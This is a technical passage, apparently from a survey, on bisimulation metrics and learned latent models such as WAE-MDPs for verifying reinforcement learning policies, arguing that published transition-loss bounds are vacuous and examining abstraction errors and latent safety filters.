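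Bartoletti and colleagues therefore use a robust semantics for PCTL that relaxes each probability threshold by a tolerance δ, so that "at least π" becomes "at least π − δ", and shifts thresholds the opposite way under a negation. If a state satisfies a formula, any state that is approximately bisimilar to it for enough steps satisfies the formula with a slightly larger tolerance. Earlier work by D'Innocenzo, Abate and Katoen also relaxes the thresholds, but by amounts that depend on the approximation error, the time limit and the Markov chain. Their guarantee covers only formulas that are robust to the error.

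Bartoletti and colleagues also point out that the quantitative μ-calculus of de Alfaro and colleagues cannot express all of PCTL, so its metric does not determine whether nested formulas transfer. A shield usually needs only a single outermost probability threshold, for which the metric is enough. If the model's violation probability is at most 0.02 and the undiscounted distance is 0.005, the real system's violation probability is at most 0.025.

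### What discounting hides

At γ = 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A system that is certain to fail at that step would therefore meet a limit of 0.02 on the discounted violation probability.

A discounted bound still says something about the first k steps. Every violation within that time has a weight of at least γᵏ, so

probability of a violation within k steps ≤ discounted violation probability / γᵏ.

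To guarantee a risk of at most 0.02 over 500 steps, the discounted probability must be below about 0.00013 at γ = 0.99, whereas 0.012 is enough at γ = 0.999. The discount factor should therefore be chosen so that 1/(1 − γ) is not much shorter than the task. For any γ, the inequality gives no useful limit on violations far beyond 1/(1 − γ) steps.

### The limit of no discounting

On a finite chain, the discounted metric rises with γ and converges to the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. In the corridor, the distance rises only to 0.02, but the limit is much larger if the real exit leaks. In the earlier example, the robot falls from the exit with probability 0.0001 per step, so it is certain to fall eventually. At γ = 0.99, this leak raises the distance between the two corridor states from 0.018 to 0.027. At γ = 1, it raises the distance from 0.02 to 0.99, as would any nonzero leak.

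Fatmi and colleagues (2025) isolate this effect with a coin version of Bian and Abate's two states. One state loops forever, and the other leaves with probability ε per step. The undiscounted distance between the two states is 0 if ε = 0 and 1 otherwise. For ε = 0.0001, the discounted distance is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 at γ = 0.9999.

Because of such jumps, we cannot simply insert a learned model's estimated probabilities into the undiscounted definition. If no fall from the exit appears in the data, the estimated distance is 0.02, but the correct distance may be 0.99. Large errors can only be underestimates, which are the dangerous kind, because small changes in the probabilities can abruptly raise the distance but not lower it.

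Fatmi and colleagues (2026) show exactly when the distance can jump. The distance between two states is continuous if and only if, under some optimal coupling, the two runs reach either different labels or the same state with probability 1. Two separate exits that loop forever do not meet this condition, but two coins that each stop at their first tails do, since both runs end in the same final state. If one coin is fair and the other lands tails with probability 0.51, their distance is only about 0.02.

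An algorithm can check the condition in polynomial time. In a 173-state protocol model, 8.3 percent of state pairs passed, compared with 94.6 percent in a 57-state oscillator model. If a pair passes, its distance cannot jump, but the condition does not determine how much the distance changes for a given error in the probabilities. Fatmi and colleagues leave that question to future work.

Some jumps in the distance have nothing to do with safety, and a better choice of labels removes them. If the labels record every toss, a fair coin and a very slightly biased one have an undiscounted distance of 1, because the long-run share of tails distinguishes them. The specification "never three tails in a row" does not depend on that share. We can form the product of the model and the specification's automaton, keep only the label "unsafe" and merge all unsafe states into one final state. A fair coin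 takes 14 tosses on average to produce three tails in a row, so with a bias of 0.001 per toss the distance is at most 0.014.

### Comparison with distances between runs

Whether a run satisfies a linear-time specification, such as an LTL formula, depends only on its sequence of labels. One could therefore compare the two systems by the total variation distance between their distributions over whole label sequences. By definition, that distance is the smallest number that bounds the difference between the two systems' probabilities of satisfying any linear-time specification.

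The undiscounted bisimulation metric is at least as large as this trace distance, by the same coupling argument as for ε-bisimulation. It can be larger when the model treats a failure as random but a hidden fault has already determined it. Suppose a robot breaks at its second step with probability 0.01. In the model, the outcome is random until the second step, but in reality the first step determines it. The trace distance is 0, but the metric is 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, almost twice the risk of failure. The metric is larger because it also accounts for formulas about the risk in an intermediate state, such as how far it has moved from 0.01 after one step. LTL cannot express these formulas.

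*Distribution-based bisimulation for labelled Markov processes* (2017) reduces this mismatch by relating distributions over states instead of single states, which brings bisimulation closer to linear-time properties. But the corresponding distances are much harder to compute. *Distribution-based Bisimulation and Bisimulation Metric in Probabilistic Automata* (Feng, Song and Zhang, 2015) proves that, for systems with actions, computing the undiscounted distance is undecidable and computing the discounted one is NP-hard. A trace distance would not avoid the jumps either, because the leaking exit changes the probability of an actual violation.

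### One policy or all actions

The metric so far assumes a fixed policy, so each state has one next-state distribution. This is enough to check a finished policy, and Delgrange and colleagues use a metric of this kind for their latent policies. Like the local loss, it contains no information about actions that the policy avoids. Suppose the robot can also run through the corridor, and running leads immediately to a fall with probability 0.01 in the model and 0.11 in reality, and otherwise to the exit. The undiscounted distance for a policy that always walks is still 0.02, but if the agent may run, the violation probability can differ by up to 0.1 between the model and reality.

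A metric over all actions finds the closest match in t for each choice available in s, then does the same with s and t exchanged. The choice that is hardest to match determines the distance. *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics* (Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini, 2016) gives an example in which one process has two transitions for the same action, at distances of ½ and ¾ from the only one available to another process. The distance between the processes is therefore ¾ times the discount factor. In the corridor with running, the distance is 0.1 without discounting.

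Castiglioni and colleagues match only transitions with the same action name, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues allow any action, or a random mixture of actions, as a match. Their metric bounds the difference between the best values that two systems can achieve, including the highest violation probability that any policy can cause, which is the quantity that matters for a shield. If we remove from both systems every action that the shield forbids, the highest violation probability of any compliant policy in the true system is at most the highest one in the model plus the distance. When the permitted actions depend on memory, such as a remaining risk budget, the state must include that memory.

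The drawback of such a guarantee is that the distance includes the model's error for every permitted action that could matter to some formula, even if no sensible agent would take it. Chatterjee and colleagues also define a directed distance, which requires every choice in one system to be matched in the other, but not vice versa. Extra options in the model then no longer increase the distance from the true system to the model.

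### The cost of computing the distance

Exact bisimilarity is quick to compute. In the 2025 experiments of Fatmi and colleagues, the standard algorithm took 0.19 seconds for a model with 111,294 states. The metric takes far more computation because it assigns a number to every pair of states, and each iteration solves an optimal transport problem for each pair.

Chen, van Breugel and Worrell proved in 2012 that bisimilarity distances can be computed in polynomial time for a Markov chain, and so for a fixed policy. Bacci, Bacci and colleagues (2017) explain in *On-the-Fly Computation of Bisimilarity Distances* that this result is of little practical help because the linear program behind it can have exponentially many constraints. Solving it requires the ellipsoid method, which is efficient in theory but slow in practice. Their method starts from a coupling of the states of interest and improves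 it step by step, exploring the rest of the system only when necessary. On randomly generated continuous-time chains, it was on average orders of magnitude faster than iteration or linear programming.

It is safe to stop the coupling method early because every coupling gives an upper bound on the distance. Iteration from 0 instead approaches the distance from below, and after k rounds the result may be too small by up to γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, it takes 688 rounds to bring this possible shortfall below 0.001.

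Even a method that repeatedly improves couplings is feasible only for small models. The 2026 implementation by Fatmi and colleagues took 312 seconds for one model with 41 states on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the largest model in their results has 173 states.

For metrics over all actions, Chatterjee and colleagues compute one round in polynomial time by linear programming. Their algorithm for the full distance uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (2019) expresses the distances as the values of a two-player game with chance moves and solves the game by repeatedly improving the players' strategies. This method works for any discount factor up to 1.

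All these algorithms need the transition probabilities of both systems, but those of the true system are unknown. When its states are continuous, as they often are, Delgrange and colleagues consider the metric intractable in practice. They instead bound it using the losses they measure on the latent model.

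## Latent models trained with Wasserstein bounds

The losses that Delgrange and colleagues use to bound the bisimulation metric come from research on video games. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) designed the DeepMDP, a latent model that compresses what an agent sees, to speed up learning. An Atari screen consists of 33,600 numbers, but a Pong player needs only the positions and velocities of three objects. A DeepMDP's encoder φ maps each screen to a short vector, and two other networks use that vector and the action to predict the reward and the next vector.

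### Reward loss and transition loss

Training a DeepMDP means reducing two prediction errors. At a state s and an action a, they are

L_R(s, a) = |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|,

L_P(s, a) = W(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)).

R is the true reward, R̄ is the predicted reward, and φP(· | s, a) is the true next-state distribution mapped through the embedding. The transition loss L_P is therefore the abstraction error measured by the Wasserstein distance. As before, a global loss is the largest value over all states and actions, and a local loss is the average under a given policy.

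Gelada and colleagues use these losses to bound the difference between a policy's value in the real system and its value in the latent model. With global losses, the difference in any state is at most

(L_R + γK L_P) / (1 − γ),

where K is a Lipschitz constant that limits how quickly the latent value changes from one latent state to another. With local losses, the same expression bounds only the average difference over the policy's stationary distribution. The local version is the practical one. A neural network learns by gradient descent on averages over sampled data, and the local losses are such averages, while a global loss depends on the single worst state.

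In one experiment, an agent earned rewards by running clockwise around a ring-shaped track, which it saw as an image of 32 by 32 pixels. A DeepMDP with a two-dimensional latent space recovered the agent's position. When the experimenters added three identical tracks, the DeepMDP mapped matching positions on all four to almost the same vector, because the choice of track has no effect on the reward. In a separate test on 60 Atari games, training a standard agent on the two losses as an extra task raised its score in nearly all of them.

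This method has a weakness when used for verification, because an encoder that maps every state to the zero vector has a transition loss of 0. The next vector is always the same, so it is easy to predict. Gelada and colleagues observed that training tends to move towards this solution early on, until the reward loss counteracts it. An accident that reduces the reward only slightly could therefore be missing from the model. In their experiments, they also assumed deterministic transitions, which reduces the Wasserstein distance to the distance between two points. They connected the losses to bisimulation metrics only in the global case.

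### From the local loss to an average distance

The latent models in Delgrange and colleagues' first paper, variational MDPs (VAE-MDPs), remove these restrictions. They have finitely many states, keep the safety labels and allow random environments. Delgrange and colleagues prove for these models the local bisimulation bound that Gelada and colleagues had thought possible but not derived.

Fix a latent policy with stationary distribution ξ, and let L be its local transition loss. Let D be the average of d(s, φ(s)) when s is drawn from ξ, where d is the discounted bisimulation metric for labels. D thus measures how differently a typical real state and its abstract state behave. The theorem is

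D ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

The proof starts from the definition of the metric. Write P(· | s) for the true next-state distribution under the policy and P̄(· | φ(s)) for the model's. Because the embedding preserves labels, s and φ(s) have the same label, so

d(s, φ(s)) = γ W_d(P(· | s), P̄(· | φ(s))).

The two distributions differ partly because one is over real states and the other over latent states, and partly because the model may be wrong. To separate these effects, we insert the real distribution mapped through the embedding, φP(· | s), between them. The triangle inequality gives

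W_d(P(· | s), P̄(· | φ(s))) ≤ W_d(P(· | s), φP(· | s)) + W_d(φP(· | s), P̄(· | φ(s))).

The last term is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions over latent states. Since d never exceeds 1, moving a unit of probability mass between two latent states adds at most 1 to this distance, so the distance is at most the total variation distance. The total variation distance is the abstraction error at s, so the average of the last term over ξ is at most L.

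For the other term, we can simply move each possible next state s′ to its own abstract state φ(s′), at a cost of d(s′, φ(s′)). The term is therefore at most the expected distance between the next state and its abstract state. Now average over ξ. If s follows the stationary distribution, then so does its successor s′, and the average is D again. Putting the pieces together,

D ≤ γ(D + L),

and solving for D gives the theorem.

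The proof depends on stationarity. If the states came from a different policy, or only from the first steps of each run, their successors would follow another distribution, and the average on the right would no longer be D. The theorem therefore assumes the system is ergodic, meaning here that a run settles into the same long-run distribution wherever it starts. Episodic tasks can meet this assumption because a new episode begins whenever one ends.

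The discounted probability of a violation differs between two states by at most the distance between them. The gap between its real and latent values, averaged over ξ, is therefore also at most γL / (1 − γ). For a particular state, such as the initial one, the bound is this number divided by the share of time the policy spends there, which makes it much larger.

### Problems with the variational model

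A VAE-MDP learns by maximising a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the observed runs. This objective replaces the Wasserstein distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. A small divergence implies a small total variation distance, by Pinsker's inequality. However, improving the training objective does not necessarily reduce L, so Delgrange and colleagues had to estimate L separately.

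During training, the encoder also often mapped all real states to one or two latent states, a failure known as posterior collapse. To prevent this, the experimenters initially rewarded the encoder for using many latent states and gradually withdrew the reward. They also trained more often on transitions whose latent states had rarely come up.

For most of the trained models, the estimated transition loss was between 0.2 and 0.6. Delgrange and colleagues write that these values bound the expected bisimulation distance, but their theorem multiplies the loss by γ / (1 − γ). This factor is at most 1 only if γ is at most ½, which is unusually small for a discount factor. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 99, so the same losses give bounds of about 20 to 59 on a distance that cannot exceed 1.

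Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, identify another flaw in the earlier VAE-MDP. Its latent states are strings of bits, and it predicts each bit of the next state independently of the others. In their three-bit example, the first bit stands for "goal" and the second for "unsafe". From its initial state, the system moves to a goal state with probability ½ and to each of two unsafe states with probability ¼. With independent bits, the best model gives the goal state a probability of 3/16. It also gives a total probability of ¼ to states that are both "goal" and "unsafe", which do not exist. Its total variation error is 9/16, even though each bit on its own has the right probability.

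The new model predicts the bits in sequence, so each bit's probability depends on the earlier ones. In principle, the model can represent any distribution over latent states.

### The Wasserstein objective

A Wasserstein auto-encoded MDP (WAE-MDP) includes the transition loss in its training objective. Training starts from a policy π that an agent has already learned in the real environment, usually a neural network that no model checker can analyse directly. It produces an encoder, a latent transition function and a distilled policy π̄, which is a latent policy that imitates π.

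Consider a single transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. In the long run, policy π produces such transitions in the real environment with certain frequencies. The latent model running under π̄ also produces transitions, which a decoder network translates back into real states and actions. Delgrange and colleagues want the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions to be small. They show that, instead of searching for the best transport plan directly, one can train an encoder that allows accurate reconstruction of the real transitions, provided that the encoded transitions have the same distribution as those the latent model generates by itself. In practice, they penalise violations of this condition and minimise

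reconstruction error + L_R + β (steady-state regulariser + L_P).

The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. A regulariser is a term added to a training objective to steer the model towards a desired property. The two regularisers here come from another triangle inequality. Encoding the real transitions and then replacing each next state with one drawn from the latent model gives a mixed distribution. Its distance from the encoded real transitions is at most the transition loss L_P, also called the transition regulariser. Its distance from the latent model's long-run distribution is the steady-state regulariser.

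The transition regulariser trains the latent model to predict what happens after each action. This is not enough for verification, because the actions during training come from π, which depends on the full real state. π can choose different actions in two real states that share a latent state, so it has no well-defined counterpart in the latent MDP. The distilled policy π̄ is well defined there, and the steady-state regulariser trains it by bringing the latent model's long-run behaviour under π̄ closer to the encoded behaviour of π.

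The objective still measures L_P on the states that π visits, but the theorem needs its average over the states that π̄ visits. If π̄ generates the data, the objective contains exactly the local losses from the theorem. Delgrange and colleagues therefore estimate the final losses under the distilled policy π̄. The resulting guarantee covers only π̄, so the original policy π could still behave dangerously in a state where π̄ does not.

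### One round of training

Computing a Wasserstein distance requires an optimal transport plan, but there is an equivalent definition that suits neural networks better:

W(μ, ν) = max over f of (average of f under μ − average of f under ν).

Here f ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the values of f at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. A network called a critic can learn such a function by trying to score samples from μ as high as possible and samples from ν as low as possible. A penalty on its gradient keeps the Lipschitz constant close to 1. WAE-MDPs use one critic for each regulariser, and a round of training goes as follows:

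1. The algorithm draws 128 stored transitions that π produced in the real environment, and the encoder converts their states and actions into latent ones.
2. From each encoded state and action, the latent model draws a next state of its own.
3. The latent model also generates separate transitions from its long-run distribution under π̄.
4. The transition critic learns to tell the real next states from those of step 2. The steady-state critic learns to tell the mixed transitions of step 2 from the generated ones of step 3.
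5. Once every 5 to 20 rounds, depending on the task, the encoder, the decoder, the latent model and the distilled policy are adjusted to reduce the reconstruction error and the differences that the critics have found.

In a continuous environment, an agent hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, so the algorithm sees only one successor of each state and can't compare the full distribution of successors with the model's. Delgrange and colleagues solve this by giving the transition critic the current state and action as additional inputs. They prove that a single such critic can attain the average Wasserstein distance over all visited states, so one successor per state is enough for training.

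If the critic is not the best function, it underestimates the Wasserstein distance. The training objective's value is therefore not a certified bound, so the experiments use a separate statistical estimate to obtain one.

Gradient descent also requires quantities that change smoothly, so the bits can take values between 0 and 1 during training. The algorithm rounds them for verification and deployment. The critics use the Euclidean distance between codes. Two different bit strings are always at least 1 apart in this distance, so after rounding, the Euclidean loss is never smaller than the total variation loss in the theorem.

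### Why the labels go into the latent code

Engineers define the safety labels by explicit rules, such as "the cart's position is at least 1.5", and the algorithm copies the results into the bits reserved for them. The encoder learns to set only the remaining bits, for example 6 of 9 when there are 3 labels.

The first step of the proof requires matching labels, which learning could not guarantee. Learned labels would usually be correct, but their errors would probably be concentrated in rare states, and unsafe states are often rare.

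Copied labels also prevent the encoder from making prediction trivial by mapping all states to the same point, as it can in DeepMDP, because the model must predict the next state's label bits too. If the model underestimates the probability of moving to an unsafe state, the difference counts towards L_P. This protection covers only the facts that engineers have labelled, and it requires that the rules can be evaluated from the agent's observations.

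### Five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested WAE-MDPs on five standard control problems with two to eight continuous state variables. For each problem, they trained a policy with an established reinforcement learning algorithm, distilled it, and computed the discounted probability of failure in the latent model. They call these checks time-to-failure properties because they test whether a failure occurs before the episode ends.

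In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and fails if the cart goes too far or the pole tilts too much. In MountainCar, a car has to get out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a jointed arm has to swing up to a target height. The agent fails either task if the episode ends before it reaches the goal. In LunarLander, the craft has to touch the ground and shut down its motors before the episode ends. In Pendulum, the agent fails if the pendulum is outside a safe range of angles at the end.

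The experimenters made the tasks ergodic by adding a reset state, with its own label, between episodes. A specification can use this label to cover only the steps up to the first reset, which is needed because a failure would be almost certain over infinitely many episodes.

The table lists the published results at γ = 0.99, together with the bound that follows from each transition loss.

| Task | Latent states | Transition loss L | Bound γL / (1 − γ) | Discounted failure probability in the model |
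|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 0.035 |

### The bounds are vacuous

A difference between two probabilities is at most 1, so none of these bounds rules anything out. In MountainCar, the latent model gives a failure probability of 0, but the real agent could fail every time without contradicting the theorem. At γ = 0.99, the bound falls below 1 only if the transition loss is below about 0.01. An error term of 0.01, which might be acceptable for a shield with a threshold of 0.02, would require a loss of about 0.0001, and LunarLander's loss is 1,300 times that.

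A sharper proof would hardly help with losses of this size. The derivation above charges a full distance of 1 for every misprediction and then adds D on top. If the error is at most ε in every state, we can avoid this double counting in the same way as Lobel and Parr did for the simulation lemma. The distance is then at most

γε / (1 − γ + γε),

which never exceeds 1. With ε = 0.131, the result is 0.93, and with CartPole's loss of 0.400 it is 0.98. If the model makes a wrong prediction with probability 0.131 at each step, it will stay together with the real system for only about eight steps on average. At γ = 0.99, events a hundred steps away still matter, so the two have plenty of time to diverge.

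Lowering γ does not make the bound useful either. The bound for LunarLander drops below 1 only when γ is less than about 0.88, and at that discount factor a crash at step 50 has a weight of roughly 0.002.

The failure values in the table are discounted too. In four of the five tasks, failure can occur only at the end of an episode, so the discount always reduces its value considerably.

The models may be better than the bounds guarantee. The published losses are upper estimates that include some ordinary randomness as error. Even an exact loss can overstate the danger, as in the two-corridor example.

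### What the experiments do establish

The 2023 experiments include a more direct comparison, but for rewards instead of failures. The experimenters ran each distilled policy in the real environment and compared its average discounted return with the return computed in the latent model. The difference was 0.04 in LunarLander and between 2.2 and 4.3 in the other tasks. If rewards lie between −½ and ½, as the theory assumes, returns at γ = 0.99 can differ by as much as 100, so the models were fairly accurate by this measure. The table of results gives the failure probability only in the latent model, so it doesn't allow the same comparison for failures. A policy can achieve almost exactly the predicted return and still fail several times as often as predicted if failures are rare or reduce the reward only slightly.

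The evidence that distillation works is stronger. In all five tasks, the distilled policies performed as well as the originals, and sometimes better. They are also far simpler. The CartPole policy, for example, chooses between two actions in each of 512 latent states. Delgrange and colleagues report that WAE-MDPs needed up to ten times fewer training steps than VAE-MDPs. In CartPole, the VAE-MDP spent its first 400,000 steps mainly on spreading real states over the latent ones, while the WAE-MDP in the table trained for 120,000 steps in total. These comparisons rest on five training runs per task and 30 episodes per measurement. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, as in some robotics simulations, proved hard to distil.

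The losses are also useful for comparing models of the same task. As training reduced the losses, the difference between real and latent returns also shrank. When WAE-MDPs and VAE-MDPs performed equally well, the WAE-MDPs had similar or lower losses. Delgrange and colleagues used the losses this way, choosing for each task the policy with the best balance between return and model quality. Comparisons between tasks are less reliable. Acrobot had the highest transition loss but a smaller difference in returns than CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum.

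For a single question about a finished policy, simple testing currently gives a much stronger guarantee than the theorem. If 1,000 independent episodes pass without a failure, the failure probability is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The advantage of a latent model is that engineers can use it to check many specifications, including ones they thought of only after collecting the data, and to see which states lead to a failure. With losses this high, its results are best treated as predictions to be tested.

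### Work since 2023

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, presents WAE-MDPs as a basis for safety analysis whose guarantees "transfer back to the original environment". The theorem does have this form, but with the published losses the transferred guarantee is vacuous. The survey also covers a more general framework that compares whole runs of the real and latent MDPs and gives conditions under which the learned model is bisimilar to the real one.

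Other recent work uses the same ideas mainly to improve learning. *Deep SPI* (2025) combines reward and transition losses with a limit on how far each update may move the policy from the previous one. The limit is needed because a new policy may visit states where the local losses have not measured the model's error. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each update improves the policy. On Atari games, the resulting algorithm was competitive with, and often better than, DeepMDPs and the widely used PPO algorithm. SPI stands for "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means that an update should not reduce the agent's return. This is a different requirement from a limit on violations. *Deep SPI* lists shielding as a direction for future research.

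*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains an encoder until the past contains no information about the next latent state or the reward beyond what the current latent state provides. If the networks are flexible enough to make perfect predictions, the optimal solution groups real states into an exact bisimulation. A network that falls short of this optimum still has some transition error, which a safety guarantee would have to take into account. The bisimulation preserves rewards, so safety labels would have to be added separately.

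## Errors from merging different states into one abstract state

A transition loss such as LunarLander's 0.131 combines two errors. The model's probabilities may be wrong because the sample was too small, and more data will reduce this estimation error. The encoder may also give the same code to real states that behave differently, so no single set of probabilities is right for all of them. More data cannot remove this merging error. *Abstraction Selection in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, 2015) points out that reducing one error tends to increase the other. A finer abstraction merges fewer real states, but it spreads the same data over more abstract states, which makes each estimate less reliable.

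### A floor under the error

Suppose a robot's brakes are either sound or worn, and the embedding maps both states to one abstract state. At each step on a ramp, the robot fails with probability 0 if its brakes are sound and 0.2 if they are worn, but the model has a single failure probability q for both. The model's error is therefore q for sound brakes and |0.2 − q| for worn ones. These errors add up to at least 0.2, so one of them is at least 0.1, whatever q is.

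The same argument works for whole distributions. If two merged states have next-state distributions that are a distance δ apart after the embedding, then by the triangle inequality the abstraction error is at least δ/2 in one of them. On the ramp, the global loss therefore cannot fall below 0.1, and the bound kε reaches 1 after ten steps even with unlimited data.

More data may not lead to the best compromise, q = 0.1. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) explain in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model learned from abstract observations approaches an average of the merged states' probabilities, weighted by each state's share of the samples. If 5 percent of the samples come from robots with worn brakes, the estimate converges to 0.01, which is wrong by 0.19 for those robots. As data accumulate, a confidence interval around the estimate narrows and eventually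 excludes their true probability of 0.2, so a shield that relies on the interval ends up using a precise estimate that is wrong for every robot.

Starre and colleagues prove a guarantee in which the two errors appear as separate terms. They adapt R-MAX, a learning algorithm that explores until it has tried every action often enough, to an agent that sees only abstract states. Merged states may differ by at most η_R in reward and by at most η_T in the probability of moving to any one abstract state. With high probability, the agent's return then falls short of the best achievable return by at most 2ε + 3g, where

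g = T η_R + ½ T(T − 1) η_T |S̄|.

Here |S̄| is the number of abstract states, and T is roughly the number of steps the best policy needs to approach its long-run return. More samples can make ε as small as desired, but g does not depend on the sample size. It also grows with the square of T, as in the older simulation lemma.

### Why the abstract process depends on history

Suppose that half of the robots have worn brakes and that the brakes never change. With q = 0.1, the model predicts a failure within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.65. The true probability is 0 for robots with sound brakes and 0.89 for those with worn brakes, which averages 0.45. The model overestimates the ten-step failure probability even for the fleet as a whole, although its average for the first step is correct.

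The model does not include a robot's history, which is evidence about its brakes. If a robot has survived ten steps, the probability that its brakes are worn is only 0.10, so its risk at the next step is about 0.02. The risk was 0.1 at the start, when the robot was in the same abstract state. The next abstract state therefore depends on the history as well as the current abstract state, so the abstract process is not Markov, even though the real one is.

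A Markov model fitted to the abstract states can also understate the probability of a violation. In an example by Starre and colleagues, an abstract state A contains two real states. The system moves to B with probability 0.6 from the first and 0.4 from the second, and otherwise it moves to C. It always returns from B to the first state and from C to the second. Each state accounts for half of the visits to A in the long run, so the fitted model moves from A to B with probability 0.5. Suppose a violation occurs when ten consecutive moves out of A all go to B. The model gives a probability of about 0.001 that the first ten moves do this, but the true probability is about 0.006 if the system starts in the first state.

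The dependence also affects how quickly the model converges. In the same example, the first two moves both lead to B with probability 0.36, whereas the product of their separate probabilities is 0.312, so the samples lack the independence that standard statistical guarantees assume. Starre and colleagues replace the usual inequality with one for martingale differences, which are quantities whose expected value is zero given everything that came before. The new inequality requires about four times as many samples for the same accuracy. It guarantees convergence only to the weighted average, so the merging error remains.

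The coupling bounds from earlier sections still hold when merging breaks the Markov property. They compare the prediction with the true behaviour in each real state, so the abstraction error already includes the merging error. A valid bound on the global loss still limits the violation probability, but the minimum loss caused by merging may make that bound too large to be useful.

### When merging is exact

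Merging adds no error if the embedding's groups are the classes of a bisimulation, so that under every action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. The sample weights then don't matter, because averaging equal probabilities gives the same result for any weights. The abstract process is Markov, and enough data will make the model exact. States in a group can still differ in other ways, such as which position inside a corridor they lead to, as long as all these positions share an abstract state.

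States are harder to group when their probabilities are only approximately equal. Three states with failure probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 form two pairs that differ by 0.1, but merging all three also combines states that differ by 0.2. A relation used for merging must therefore be transitive, and ε-bisimilarity is not. Spork and colleagues study a transitive version and prove that deciding whether it relates two chains is NP-complete.

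### Hidden heat and hidden rice

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that a safety filter, which overrides unsafe actions much as a shield does, can fail when its observations lack relevant information. In one task, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. A filter trained on colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also received infrared images lifted it every time. Colour images show temperature poorly, so the first filter's latent code could not reliably separate safe states from unsafe ones.

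In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images showed a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The code could therefore represent the safety label correctly and still merge states with different futures. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a risk below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a tactile sensor made this mistake only once.

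An abstraction can merge states with different safety labels even when a classifier usually predicts those labels correctly. A simple classifier identified the wax's safety label from the codes of colour images with 87 percent accuracy. But the experimenters estimated that these codes removed only 22 percent of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80 percent for infrared images.

### A proof that transfer can be impossible

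In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) ask when an encoder that discards part of the state still allows a guarantee about the physical system. They study deterministic systems in continuous time, with a controller that sees only the code z. A function h scores the safety of each real state, and a state is safe if h ≥ 0. A certificate B gives each code a score that is never higher than the value of h at any reachable state with that code, so the real state must be safe if B(z) ≥ 0.

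They then construct a system for which no certificate exists. In a simple version, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the code keeps only x. The controller sets the rate of change of x directly, while y changes at the rate x + y. The safety score is h = 1 − x − y. Suppose the controller does nothing. If the system starts at x = 0 and y = 0, the score stays at 1. If it starts at x = 0 and y = 0.01, y grows exponentially, and the score becomes negative after 4.6 time units and keeps falling without limit.

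The code is 0 at all times in both runs, and the latent model predicts it perfectly. A certificate would need a single number B(0) below all the scores in the second run, and no such number exists. A runtime monitor cannot distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one, even with the complete history of codes and control inputs, because both runs produce the same history.

The same failure occurs in a cartpole simulation if the code contains only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position, so the model can predict both variables exactly even when the cart leaves the track. Two runs with identical codes ended at opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0.

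The abstraction error can be zero despite this failure because the embedding does not preserve the safety label. If a bit of the code recorded whether h ≥ 0, that bit would flip when the second run became unsafe. The model could not predict when the flip would happen, so the hidden coordinate would cause abstraction error. Copying safety labels into the code, as Delgrange and colleagues do, would expose the failure, but the label cannot be determined from colour images of hot wax.

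The construction needs a hidden coordinate y that never affects the code, grows over time and lowers the safety score without limit. If the score can fall by at most 1 as y grows, subtracting 1 from the latent score gives a valid certificate, even though y is still hidden and unstable. Mootz and colleagues prove that for linear systems, under some technical conditions, the guarantee transfers with a finite margin exactly when safety does not depend on any hidden direction that grows. Engineers who know the system's equations can check this before training a controller. In a probabilistic setting, the counterpart of a missing certificate is a vacuous bound, because a violation probability cannot exceed 1.

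### How much safety varies within one code

When a certificate is possible, its strength depends on the set of reachable real states that share a code, which Mootz and colleagues call a fiber. They choose a reference state in each fiber and define the fiber defect D(z) as the largest amount by which the safety score of any other state in the fiber falls below that of the reference. If the latent score B(z) is no higher than the reference state's true score, then

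h ≥ B(z) − D(z)

for every reachable state with code z. Keeping B(z) itself from falling too far requires a separate margin for model error.

The defect is at most the width of the fiber times the fastest rate at which the safety score changes along it. The fiber stays narrow if the hidden dynamics contract, meaning that differences between hidden states shrink over time. If these differences shrink at rate a, if the hidden state starts within V₀ of zero, and if outside influences push it at a rate of at most κ, then the width is at most 2(V₀ + κ/a).

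To illustrate this, Mootz and colleagues fix x at 0.5 and let y change at the rate x − ay, where y starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The true score is h = 1 − x − 0.5y, and the latent score, 1 − x, is always 0.5. The last column shows the guarantee derived from the width formula.

| Contraction rate a | Fiber defect | Lowest true score | Lowest score guaranteed by the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
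| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.0 | −5.3 |

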